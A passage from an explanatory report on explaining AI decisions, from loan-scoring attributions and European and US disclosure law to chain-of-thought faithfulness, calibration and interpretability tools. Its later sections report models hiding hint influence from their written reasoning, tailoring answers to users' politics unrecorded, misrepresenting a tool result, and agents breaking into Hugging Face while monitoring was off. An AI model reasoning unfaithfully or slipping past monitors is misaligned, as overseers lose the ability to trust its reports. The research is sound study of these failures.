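| Access | Queries are enough for Kernel SHAP, but Tree SHAP needs the model itself | Queries | Queries, though a search with the model itself can be faster |
| Choices and data | A baseline, usually a sample of past borrowers | Realistic ranges for the altered copies, and a rule for weighting them | A measure of distance, and a list of inputs that people can change |
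| Result | Points gained or lost through each input | The importance of each input near this case | An altered record that would pass |
| What the reader needs to know | Whom the bank compared her with | How wide a neighbourhood the simple model covers | That other changes might also have worked |

The refused applicant cannot use any of these methods herself, because they require hundreds or thousands of scores and she has only one. Only the bank or the vendor can run the model that many times. *XALIGN* (2026) mentions Google's What-If Tool, which lets an engineer change the inputs and see how the prediction changes, but that too is for people who already have the model.

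Readers of SHAP and LIME explanations also need to know that these methods show what moved the model's score, which may have little to do with what makes people repay. Suppose a model gives lower scores to people who apply late at night. SHAP would correctly attribute a six-point drop in an applicant's score to the hour, but applying at noon would not make her more likely to repay. People in financial trouble may apply at night more often, and the model may have learned to use the hour as a sign of that trouble. Inputs that rise and fall together cause further confusion. If income and rent carry much the same information, a model may rely on either, so a value of zero for rent does not show that the applicant's housing costs are irrelevant to her finances.

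### When explanations disagree

Analysts often get different answers when they run several methods on the same prediction, which Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues called "the disagreement problem" in a 2022 paper. *XALIGN* reports that the working data scientists Krishna's team interviewed commonly met such disagreements and had no efficient way to make sense of them. The team also compared six methods on four benchmarks. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that the median rank correlation between methods widely treated as interchangeable was below 0.5. A correlation of 1 means that two methods rank the inputs in the same order, and 0 means that their rankings are unrelated.

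*Local Additive Feature Attribution* also argues that many of these comparisons are unfair. Two methods may use different baselines or altered records, or explain different outputs of the model, so they measure different quantities and should not be expected to agree. An analyst should check for these differences before drawing any conclusion. *XALIGN* treats disagreement as a source of insight into the model. The two positions are compatible. In the loan example, LIME with narrow weights puts debts at 25 points and SHAP puts them at 20, and an analyst who works out why will discover the extra penalty for low income combined with heavy debts.

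Better software won't remove the problem entirely. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a proof by Blair Bilodeau and colleagues that no attribution method can satisfy all of a short list of reasonable requirements, including that the values add up to the prediction and, roughly, that they reflect what the model does. So someone has to choose which requirement to give up, and in practice that person works for the bank or its vendor. The applicant sees one explanation without knowing that another method would have produced a different one.

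### How people use explanations

Even data scientists misread these tools. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists using SHAP and a type of model designed to be readable. The researchers had planted common faults in the data, such as missing ages filled in with a single number. They then surveyed 197 more data scientists. Participants tended to trust the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed.

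In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran several experiments with a total of 3,800 lay participants. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model that used either two or eight inputs, and they saw either its full workings or only its predictions. Those who saw the workings of the two-input model were better at anticipating its predictions, but they did not follow its advice more closely when doing so would have helped them. Participants who saw the workings of either model were also worse at noticing large mistakes, such as an overpriced apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suspected that the extra information overloaded them.

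These experiments are several years old, and later evidence is mixed. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reviews several user studies. In the largest, by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, over 1,500 people worked with a model's recommendations, and those who saw explanations were more likely to accept the recommendations, even when the model was wrong. The review also cites a 2024 survey of such studies, which found inconsistent results for trust, understanding and performance. Some inconsistency is expected because an explanation that helps a doctor with a scan may not help a loan officer with a score.

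A newer approach is to have a language model explain the charts in words. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) tested this in seven scenarios. With a written explanation, participants rated their own understanding 0.35 points higher and their trust 0.26 points higher. Nearly all of the increase in trust was statistically associated with the feeling of understanding. The results were much the same among the 75 participants who passed every attention check, so careless answers probably don't explain them. But both ratings measure what people felt. The data scientists in Kaur's study also felt that they understood their charts, so a fluent paragraph could make the same problem worse.

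Researchers need to measure decisions to find out whether explanations improve them. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment in which analysts judge cases with different versions of Shapley values and with no explanation, while the screen layout stays the same. The researchers compare accuracy, confidence and time. If confidence rises but accuracy doesn't, the explanation has reassured the analysts without making their judgments more accurate. A bank could run the same test on its loan officers before buying an explanation tool, as long as it had past cases with known outcomes.

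### Models simple enough to read

Cynthia Rudin argues in her 2019 article *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* that organisations should avoid most of these difficulties by using models that people can read directly. If an explanation matched a complicated model perfectly, she says, it would amount to the model and nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong for some people, and the applicant cannot tell whether she is one of them.

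The example model is simple enough to write out in full. Everyone starts with 50 points and loses 10 for a low income, 15 for heavy debts, and another 10 for having both. The applicant can see why she scored 15 and what would have secured the loan, without anyone having to choose a baseline or a weighting rule.

Rudin also disputes the common belief that a readable model must be less accurate. Her claim is mainly about data in which each input already means something, such as income or the number of missed payments, where she finds that simple models usually perform about as well as complicated ones. In 2018, for example, the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest in which teams had to explain a black-box model of how people repay home-equity loans. Rudin's team submitted a readable model instead and reported that it was about as accurate as the best black boxes.

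The argument for readable models has limits. A single pixel or word means little by itself, and nobody has built a readable substitute for a large language model. Vendors' usual reasons for secrecy are also stronger for a model that fits on one page, though gaming is less of a worry if applicants can gain points only by paying off debts. A harder objection is that, in the apartment experiments, seeing all of the readable model's workings made people worse at catching errors. A readable model gives an assessor something definite to check, but a busy loan officer may still not check it.

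Rudin seems to have the better case for consumer credit, where the inputs are mostly plain facts about money. A vendor who wants to sell a bank a more complicated model should have to show how much accuracy the complexity adds.

### The right to an explanation in Europe

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a machine alone makes a decision that significantly affects them. For years scholars disagreed about what this meant. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) describes readings ranging from a limited right to be informed to a full right to an explanation. The disagreement arose because the regulation mentions an explanation only in recital 71, which is part of its preamble, not its binding articles.

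The EU's highest court settled much of this in a February 2025 case. A mobile operator in Austria had refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month phone contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that indicated very good credit, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

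In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy this right, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. LIME might not meet the "actually applied" standard, because its surrogate only imitates the model that made the decision, though the Court did not discuss particular techniques.

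An explanation that CK could understand would not necessarily let her check whether it was true. An expert appointed by the Austrian court had wanted the company to supply the formula, CK's value for each factor, and a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could verify the account. The company objected that this would expose trade secrets. The Court of Justice ruled that such a company must show the disputed material to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. It also ruled that Austria could not generally deny access whenever a trade secret was at stake. Officials and judges therefore have to do the checking, and they may need an expert, as the court in Vienna did.

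The right covers only decisions that a machine makes alone. In an earlier judgment, *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court held that when a lender relies decisively on a score from another company, the score itself counts as the automated decision (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026). This makes it harder for a bank to avoid the right by having an officer sign each refusal.

Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions that people make based on a system's output. Under the text reproduced in Prighter's *Article 86*, an affected person can obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article applies to most uses that the Act classes as high-risk, and Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) confirms that these include assessing creditworthiness.

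The right's start date is less clear. It was originally 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the postponement to 2 December 2027 as covering sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. On a literal reading, the right already applies. However, the rules defining high-risk systems are in Chapter III, so a bank could argue that there are no high-risk systems for Article 86 to cover until December 2027.

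### Refusal notices in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, from America's Credit Unions, explains that Regulation B requires a lender either to state its specific reasons in writing or to tell the applicant that she can request them within 60 days. The lender must give the principal reasons, and saying that she failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The sentence "we refused your application because of your credit assessment" would therefore break the rule. The regulation's text, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, also bars a lender from ticking the closest reason on a standard form if it was not the real one.

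These notices resemble attribution more than counterfactuals, because they list what counted against the applicant and need not include what would have changed the result. They also depend on a baseline. The CFPB, the federal regulator of consumer finance, publishes an official interpretation of the rule that allows a lender to compare the applicant either with all applicants or with those who only just passed. In the example, the borrower with a low income and ordinary debts only just passed, with 40 points. Compared with that borrower, the applicant lost points only for her debts, so her letter would list one reason. Compared with the ordinary borrower, she lost points for both her income and her debts, so it would list two.

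CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022–03* (2022) stated that lenders must give specific reasons for a refusal even when their algorithms make those reasons hard to identify. The CFPB withdrew the circular in May 2025, but the requirement in Regulation B did not depend on it. The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, but the core changes listed in National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* do not concern refusal notices. One change removes liability under the regulation for practices that disadvantage a group without intent to discriminate. Refusal notices are a poor way to detect such practices because each notice covers only one person.

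## What language models say about their own reasoning and confidence

Suppose the bank gives its loan files to a language model and asks for recommendations. The model writes a page of reasoning that weighs the applicant's debts against her income in ordinary sentences, then advises refusing her the loan. The loan officer can read this page without knowing about baselines or weighting rules. No other disclosure about an AI system is as easy to read, but nothing guarantees that the page reports what led to the recommendation. The file may have contained a note from the branch manager, "I'd turn this one down", and the model may have followed the note but written only about debts and income.

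A chain of thought is the text a language model writes as working before its final answer. Its faithfulness is the degree to which it reports what produced that answer. If a bank copied an unfaithful chain of thought into a loan refusal letter, it would give the applicant something other than the real reason, which American lending rules forbid.

### Why the text can mislead

A language model writes a word or part of a word at a time, computing each from all the text so far. Writing out its working helps it much as scratch paper helps a person, because later steps can use earlier results. This written working, called a chain of thought, can therefore affect the answer, unlike a SHAP chart, which somebody produces after the decision. But developers train these models largely by rewarding correct final answers, whether or not the words before them describe how the model got there.

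*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways a model's chain of thought can be unfaithful, and each needs its own test.

- The model may settle on an answer early and then write a justification for it. Researchers test for this by planting something that sways the answer and checking whether the text mentions it.
- Writing may help the model compute even though the words don't describe the computation. Researchers cut or corrupt the text and see whether the answer gets worse.
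- The exact wording may carry information that an ordinary reader would miss. Researchers paraphrase the text and see whether performance drops.

Readable reasoning can also include a lot of text that doesn't affect the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites Boppana and colleagues, who found that models often keep writing long after their answer is fixed.

### Planting a hint

The most common test uses a hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran it as follows.

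1. The model answers a multiple-choice question, and the researcher records its choice.
2. The model answers the same question with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as "A Stanford professor who is an expert in this subject believes the answer is C".
3. If the model switches to C, the researcher counts the hint as having influenced it.
4. For those cases only, a judge, usually another language model, reads the chain of thought and decides whether it acknowledges the hint.

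The score is the share of influenced answers in which the text acknowledges the hint. If a hint changes 200 out of 1,000 answers and the text acknowledges it in 50 of those 200, the model scores 25%. The other 800 answers don't count because the hint had no visible effect on them.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they arranged the worked examples in the prompt so that the correct option was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often, but gave other reasons for it in their explanations. In another version, the prompt suggested a particular answer, and the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 fell by about 36 percentage points when it had no worked examples. Two years later, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested models trained to write out long reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged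 the hints that had changed its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that acknowledged it, so length is not a sign of faithfulness. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases in which a model wrote that it saw no hints in the question while using one.

### Newer measurements

Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers. The rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size did not predict its rate well.

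These figures look much better than Anthropic's, but they are hard to compare. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in the earlier one. Young puts the difference down to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a looser definition of acknowledgement. The definition matters a great deal, as two ways of judging the same texts show:

| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged, by a single AI judge | Acknowledged, by keyword search and a panel of AI judges |
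|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The single judge had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint, while the keyword search accepted any text with a phrase such as "the professor said". A text that mentions the professor once and then argues entirely from chemistry would pass the search, but the judge might reject it. This difference probably explains most of the gap in the second row. Readers therefore learn little from a headline faithfulness score unless they know how the researchers defined faithfulness.

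Planting a hint in an exam question also differs from how people use these systems in 2026. Many models now work as agents that fetch emails, files and web pages through software tools, and this material may sway their answers. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) designed a test for this situation in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. In one scenario, a user asks about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the model has material that reveals the user's politics. The material is either a plain summary or raw data, such as a browsing history, and it arrives either in the user's message or through a tool. The researchers checked whether the model tailored its answer to the user's politics and whether its chain of thought recorded a decision to do so.

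All 15 models tested, including DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6, recorded the decision less often when the material came through a tool rather than a message, and less often when they had to infer the preference. Depending on the model, the share of all answers that followed the preference without recording the decision was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for tools than for messages. A bank that has its model look up a customer's correspondence is using a tool, the case in which these unrecorded decisions were more common.

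Gema and colleagues tried two remedies. When they told models to attribute every piece of information to its source, the gap between tools and messages narrowed on seven models and widened on four. On some of the seven, it narrowed only because the models did worse with messages. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning made little difference.

### How much the omissions matter

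*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint, because any short account leaves things out and an incomplete account is different from a false one. The objection has some force, but for the refused applicant, leaving out the manager's note matters.

Hint tests may also make a model's written reasoning look less useful than it is. A model can copy a professor's answer without writing out any reasoning, but it needs to do so for a long calculation or a plan with many steps. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites two studies that found reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform the task. Reading the reasoning may therefore help people catch serious misbehaviour, which usually takes several steps. According to Davies and Bearman, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July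 2026, the company said that its chain-of-thought monitoring, which was switched off at the time, would probably have caught them, though this is the company's assessment of its own system.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ask a different question: does an explanation help somebody predict what the model will do next? Suppose a model decides that a patient has heart disease and explains why. A second model, the predictor, must guess the first model's answer for a similar patient, perhaps one who is ten years younger. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. If age drove the diagnosis and the explanation mentions age, the second guess should be better. The measure is

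gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the gain is 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 30% of the possible improvement. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, the gains ran from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those written by other models, even stronger ones, that had given the same answer. This suggests that a model's explanations contain some information about it that an outsider would not have.

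Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong guess. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose to go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men.

So explanations from current models are informative on average, but any one of them may be badly wrong. An engineer who reads thousands of them can learn how a model tends to behave, while the refused applicant has only one and cannot tell whether it is accurate. The predictors in this study were also language models, and people might gain less from the same explanations.

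### What developers must do, and who sees the original

A developer can easily make a model's chain of thought less informative by accident. If the software that grades a model in training penalises certain thoughts, the model may learn to leave them out while behaving as before. OpenAI therefore aims to keep its automated graders from seeing the chain of thought, but it disclosed in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* that graders had seen it in part of the training of several models. The company reported no clear loss of monitorability, meaning how well somebody can detect misbehaviour by reading the chain of thought. In a published review, Redwood Research mostly agreed with the analysis.

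The design of the model also matters, because some designs let a model do more of its reasoning internally and less in writing. Davies and Bearman want developers to show qualified outsiders the relevant parts of a model's design as well as its written reasoning. A new model's reasoning can also be harder to monitor than its predecessor's, as OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports for GPT-6 Astra.

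Outsiders can follow such changes only if developers measure them and publish the results. OpenAI has released test data and code for this purpose and added results to the system cards of some older models. Davies and Bearman compared the published material of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind against five indicators. All three companies fully reported how much the chain of thought helps a monitor that can already see the model's actions. They only partly reported on outside access, readability, faithfulness and how much harmful behaviour their monitors catch. Because they use different tests, a reader cannot rank the companies.

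The public often doesn't see a model's original reasoning text. ChatGPT has shown a summary instead since OpenAI's first reasoning models, a practice the *o1 system card* explained in 2024. Companies withhold the full text because competitors could train their own models on it and because it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer omits. Some assessors get the full text, as METR did for a pilot risk assessment. Anyone with the hardware can also run an open-weight model and read everything it writes.

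In Young's keyword count, models mentioned the hint in their written reasoning in about 87.5% of the cases where it influenced them, but in their final answer in about 28.6%. For OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young's word "suppress" may be too strong, since a model has little reason to discuss a professor's opinion in its final answer to a multiple-choice question. Still, the loan officer would miss the manager's influence if he read only the recommendation.

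Even a model's original reasoning text may not remain easy to read. When OpenAI published extracts from its agents' reasoning after one incident, it added plain-language interpretations. Davies and Bearman propose that developers score readability from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow).

### Stated confidence

A model can also disclose how likely its answer is to be right. The officer might ask for a percentage, or the model might write "I'm fairly sure". An engineer with access to the model's internal values can instead read the probability the model assigned to its answer. This probability can differ from the confidence the model states, and a reader usually sees only the stated confidence.

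A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its record, so that about 90% of the answers it gives at 90% confidence are right. Checking this takes a set of questions with known answers. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by stated confidence, finds the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps in proportion to the size of the groups:

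ECE = Σ (n_b ÷ N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. Suppose a model answers 200 questions:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 70 | 0.20 |
| 60% | 100 | 55 | 0.05 |

Each group contains half the answers, so the error is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.125. On average, the stated confidence is off by 12.5 percentage points.

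The single figure doesn't show the more useful fact that the model is badly overconfident when it states near-certainty. The smaller gap may be chance, since a model that was right 60% of the time in the long run would quite often get 55 out of 100. Stated confidence can also have a low error without being useful. If this model, which got 125 of 200 answers right, had stated 62.5% every time, its error would have been zero, but nobody could have used the figure to decide which answers to check.

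Training can damage calibration. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives a calibration error, based on the model's internal probabilities, of 0.007 on a set of exam questions before the final stage of training and 0.074 afterwards. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023), Miao Xiong and colleagues instead asked models to state their confidence as a percentage. The answers mostly fell between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, and were generally too high. Both results concern old models, and an organization would need to test the model it uses on its own kind of question.

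Readers also misjudge how reliable a model's answers are. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues showed people answers with the models' usual explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People's estimates were higher than the models' internal probabilities and were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match the internal probabilities, with phrases such as "I am not sure", both gaps narrowed.

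Plain expressions of doubt can also improve decisions. Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people medical questions and answers from a fictional AI search engine. People who saw answers beginning with phrases like "I'm not sure, but" agreed with the system less often and got more questions right, though they still accepted some wrong answers. Such phrases are easy to add and take no training to understand, and users say they want them. They help only if they appear on the answers that are likely to be wrong, which requires the developer to have measured the system's calibration.

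### Citing a source

A source citation avoids much of the difficulty with faithfulness, because a reader can check the cited claim without access to the model. When a model writes that a lender must give its reasons within a certain time and links to the regulation, the officer can open the link and see whether it supports the claim. This works even if the model wrote the sentence first and found the page afterwards. The citation doesn't explain why the model recommended refusal.

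For citations to work, the developer has to connect the model to a search system and attach links to particular statements. Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang tested four AI search engines in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023) and found that citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences, and that 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they accompanied.

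Later systems still made many such errors. Kevin Wu and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on medical questions, using an automated checker that agreed with a consensus of doctors 88% of the time. Even for GPT-4o with web search, the cited sources did not support about 30% of the individual statements. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists in 18 countries review some 3,000 answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The journalists found serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31% of the answers. Current models may well do better. The three studies counted different things, so their results don't form a trend.

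General literacy is enough to check a citation to a news story, but checking one to a clinical trial or a banking regulation takes more expertise. It also takes time, which few people seem to spend. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that, when a Google search page showed an AI summary, they clicked a link in the summary on 1% of visits.

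## Studying what happens inside a model

A loan officer can't tell from the model's chain of thought whether the branch manager's note influenced its recommendation, because the chain of thought may leave the note out. An engineer with the model's weights can instead examine the numbers the model computes between reading the loan file and writing its recommendation.

A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and processes them in a series of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, usually several thousand, called an activation. A single number in the list rarely means anything by itself, so researchers look for directions, which are fixed patterns across the whole list. There is good evidence that many concepts correspond to directions and that an activation is roughly a sum of a few directions.

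### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. An engineer could build one to test whether the activations encode the fact that somebody senior opposes a loan.

1. She collects several hundred loan files, some with such a note and some without, and labels them.
2. She runs the model on each file and saves the activation at one layer and one token.
3. She fits a logistic regression that predicts the label from the activation.
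4. She tests it on new files, preferably with notes in quite different words.

The regression has the form

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here x is the activation, w is a list of learned weights, b is a constant, and p is the estimated probability that the file contains a note. The weights form a direction, and w·x measures how far the activation extends in that direction. Running a trained probe takes very little computation, so a company could apply it to every request.

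However, somebody has to think of the concept in advance and build a dataset for it. Even then, a successful probe shows only that the information is present. The model has read the note, so its activations will probably contain some trace of it even if the note didn't affect the recommendation. To test for an effect, the engineer can remove the direction from the activations and see whether the recommendation changes.

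### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds directions without anyone naming the concepts first. It is a small network that breaks each activation into a few parts and rebuilds the activation from them. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, describe the version that Google DeepMind trained on its open-weight Gemma 2 models:

- Encoding: f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)
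- Reconstruction: x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec
- Loss: L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀

The encoder turns the activation x into a much longer list, f(x), with one entry for each feature the SAE has learned. The function σ keeps each entry that exceeds its threshold and sets the rest to zero. Each column of W_dec is a direction, and the reconstruction x̂ is the sum of these directions weighted by the entries in f(x). The b terms are learned constants. Training minimizes the loss, which is the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty of λ for every feature in use.

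Suppose an activation has only two numbers, (3, 4), and an SAE has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation's dot products with these directions are 3, 4 and 5. If every threshold is 4.5, only the 5 is kept, and the reconstruction is 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). This is exact and uses one feature, so the loss is λ. The SAE could also rebuild the activation as 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1), but that uses two features, so the loss would be 2λ. The penalty of λ for each active feature therefore leads training to favour the one-feature reconstruction.

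At this stage a feature is a direction with no name. Software finds the passages on which the feature is most active, and a person or another language model labels it by describing what those passages have in common. A cautious researcher then checks the label on new passages, because a feature that seems to respond to loans may respond to any mention of money.

### Following a feature into a circuit

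Features show what a model represents, but not how one feature leads to another. *Circuit Tracing*, which Anthropic's interpretability team published in 2025, introduced a way to trace these links.

1. Researchers train a replacement for the parts of the model that process each token separately. The replacement works with sparse features, much as an SAE does, and imitates the output of the parts it stands in for.
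2. They run one prompt and hold fixed the model's attention patterns, which determine the earlier tokens it draws information from. The influence of one feature on another then becomes linear, so software can calculate it as a single number.
3. The software draws an attribution graph, with features as points and influences as arrows between them.
4. Researchers label the features, group similar ones, and test the account by changing a feature in the original model.

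*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a circuit in Claude Opus 4.6. A user gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and asked it to use a code tool. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict.

The researchers broke down the model's activations at each token into features. One feature, labelled "ends with 91", was active across the original problem, which means the model had worked out the answer before it called the tool. A second feature, "ends in 92", was active on the tool's result. In the attribution graph, both features fed into the final answer, but the first had more influence. The model had relied on its own earlier calculation, although a user would assume that the number came from the tool. A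 bank that tells a model to use its approved affordability calculator would want to know if the model used its own answer instead.

The graph describes both the replacement and the original model, so it raises the same worry as LIME's surrogate. According to Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a set of notes on the paper, even the largest replacement matched the original model's most likely next token on only 50% of prompts. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) accordingly describes the graphs as revealing a model's steps "(partially)".

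### Turning activity into words

Newer tools produce words directly. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for internal patterns that a model could readily put into words if the occasion arose. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a tiny change in an activation at one layer would change the model's final layer, at the same token and at later ones. They average this over 1,000 prompts to get one matrix for each layer:

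J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final ÷ ∂h_ℓ

word scores = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

J_ℓ converts h_ℓ, the activation at layer ℓ, into the form that the final layer uses. The norm function rescales the result, the model's own table, W_U, turns it into a score for each token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The output is a ranked list of words. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read fabricated search results, the list included "fake", "fraud" and "injection", even where the model's answer expressed no such suspicion.

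The researchers also tested whether these patterns affect what the model does. While the model read a Spanish passage, they replaced its internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, but continued the text in Spanish when asked only to do that. The lens therefore seems to detect what the model uses for flexible reasoning and to miss much of its routine processing. The patterns it finds account for less than 10% of the variation in any layer's activations. A model might mark down applicants from certain postcodes through a routine association without "postcode" appearing on the list.

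An activation oracle is a second language model that answers a researcher's questions about an activation, such as "What language is this text in?" The question itself can lead the oracle to make a plausible guess. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, rewording a question could shift the scores by 10% in either direction.

Their main proposal, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), avoids asking a question. It uses two further copies of the model under study.

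1. One copy receives a single activation and writes a few paragraphs about it.
2. The other copy receives only those paragraphs and tries to reproduce the activation.
3. Training rewards both copies when the reproduction is close to the original.

The error is the squared difference, as in the first part of the SAE's loss. The finished tools recover 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. The error measure does not reward true statements or even readable ones. The text is readable largely because the team first trained both copies on ordinary summaries, and the quality of the text declined with further training.

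NLAs have helped find one real fault. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in other languages. In one case it replied in Russian, and the NLA text had referred to a Russian speaker long before the reply began. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" in the message to "champagne". They suspected bad training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

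### What the work costs

| Technique | What somebody must build | What comes out | What the reader must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Labelled examples of one concept | The probability that the concept is present | Presence does not prove influence |
| Sparse autoencoder | A dictionary of directions for each layer studied | Active features with labels | Labels can be wrong and concepts can be missing |
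| Circuit tracing | A replacement for part of the model | A graph for one prompt | How closely the replacement matches the model |
| Jacobian lens | One averaged matrix per layer | A ranked list of words | It finds only concepts that fit in a single token |
| NLA | Two trained copies of the model | Paragraphs | Some statements are false |

All of these methods need white-box access, meaning access to the weights and all internal values, with freedom to modify the model. The computing and storage they need vary widely. Lieberum and colleagues trained more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million features in total, each on 4 to 16 billion tokens of text. This took over 20% of the computing used to train GPT-3. They also saved about 20 pebibytes of activations, enough to fill about 22,500 one-terabyte drives. People can't label 30 million features by hand, so another language model has to do most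 of the labelling, and its mistakes end up in the tool's labels.

An NLA takes a lot of computation to use as well as to train. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that the tool writes hundreds of tokens for every activation it reads, so running it on every token of a long conversation is impractical. The Jacobian lens needs much less computation. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, built one for the open-weight model Qwen 3.6 27B from 25 short prompts. His review is part of Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues' *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), which Anthropic invited. For a Qwen model about 15 times larger, a lens based on four prompts took around an hour on eight high-end processors.

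The cost of skilled labour is harder to estimate. *Gemma Scope* has ten authors and the NLA paper has twenty. Some of the work is now easier to delegate to coding agents. One that was given Gurnee's paper reproduced the lens fairly well, though Nanda advises people to check the result carefully.

### What outsiders can do

Once a developer or research group publishes its tools, others can avoid most of this expense. Neuronpedia, a public website, lets visitors browse Gemma Scope's features, draw attribution graphs, read Jacobian lens output and try NLAs, all on open-weight models and without programming. Researchers can also download the SAEs, the circuit-tracing library and the NLA training code. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small lens example on an open model for general readers.

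Open weights also let outsiders test a developer's scientific claims. Using Qwen, Nanda and two junior researchers confirmed the main findings about the Jacobian lens, including some of the results on concepts that models share across languages. They could not reproduce the results on poetry and arithmetic, which Nanda thinks could be due to their own mistakes or to a weaker model.

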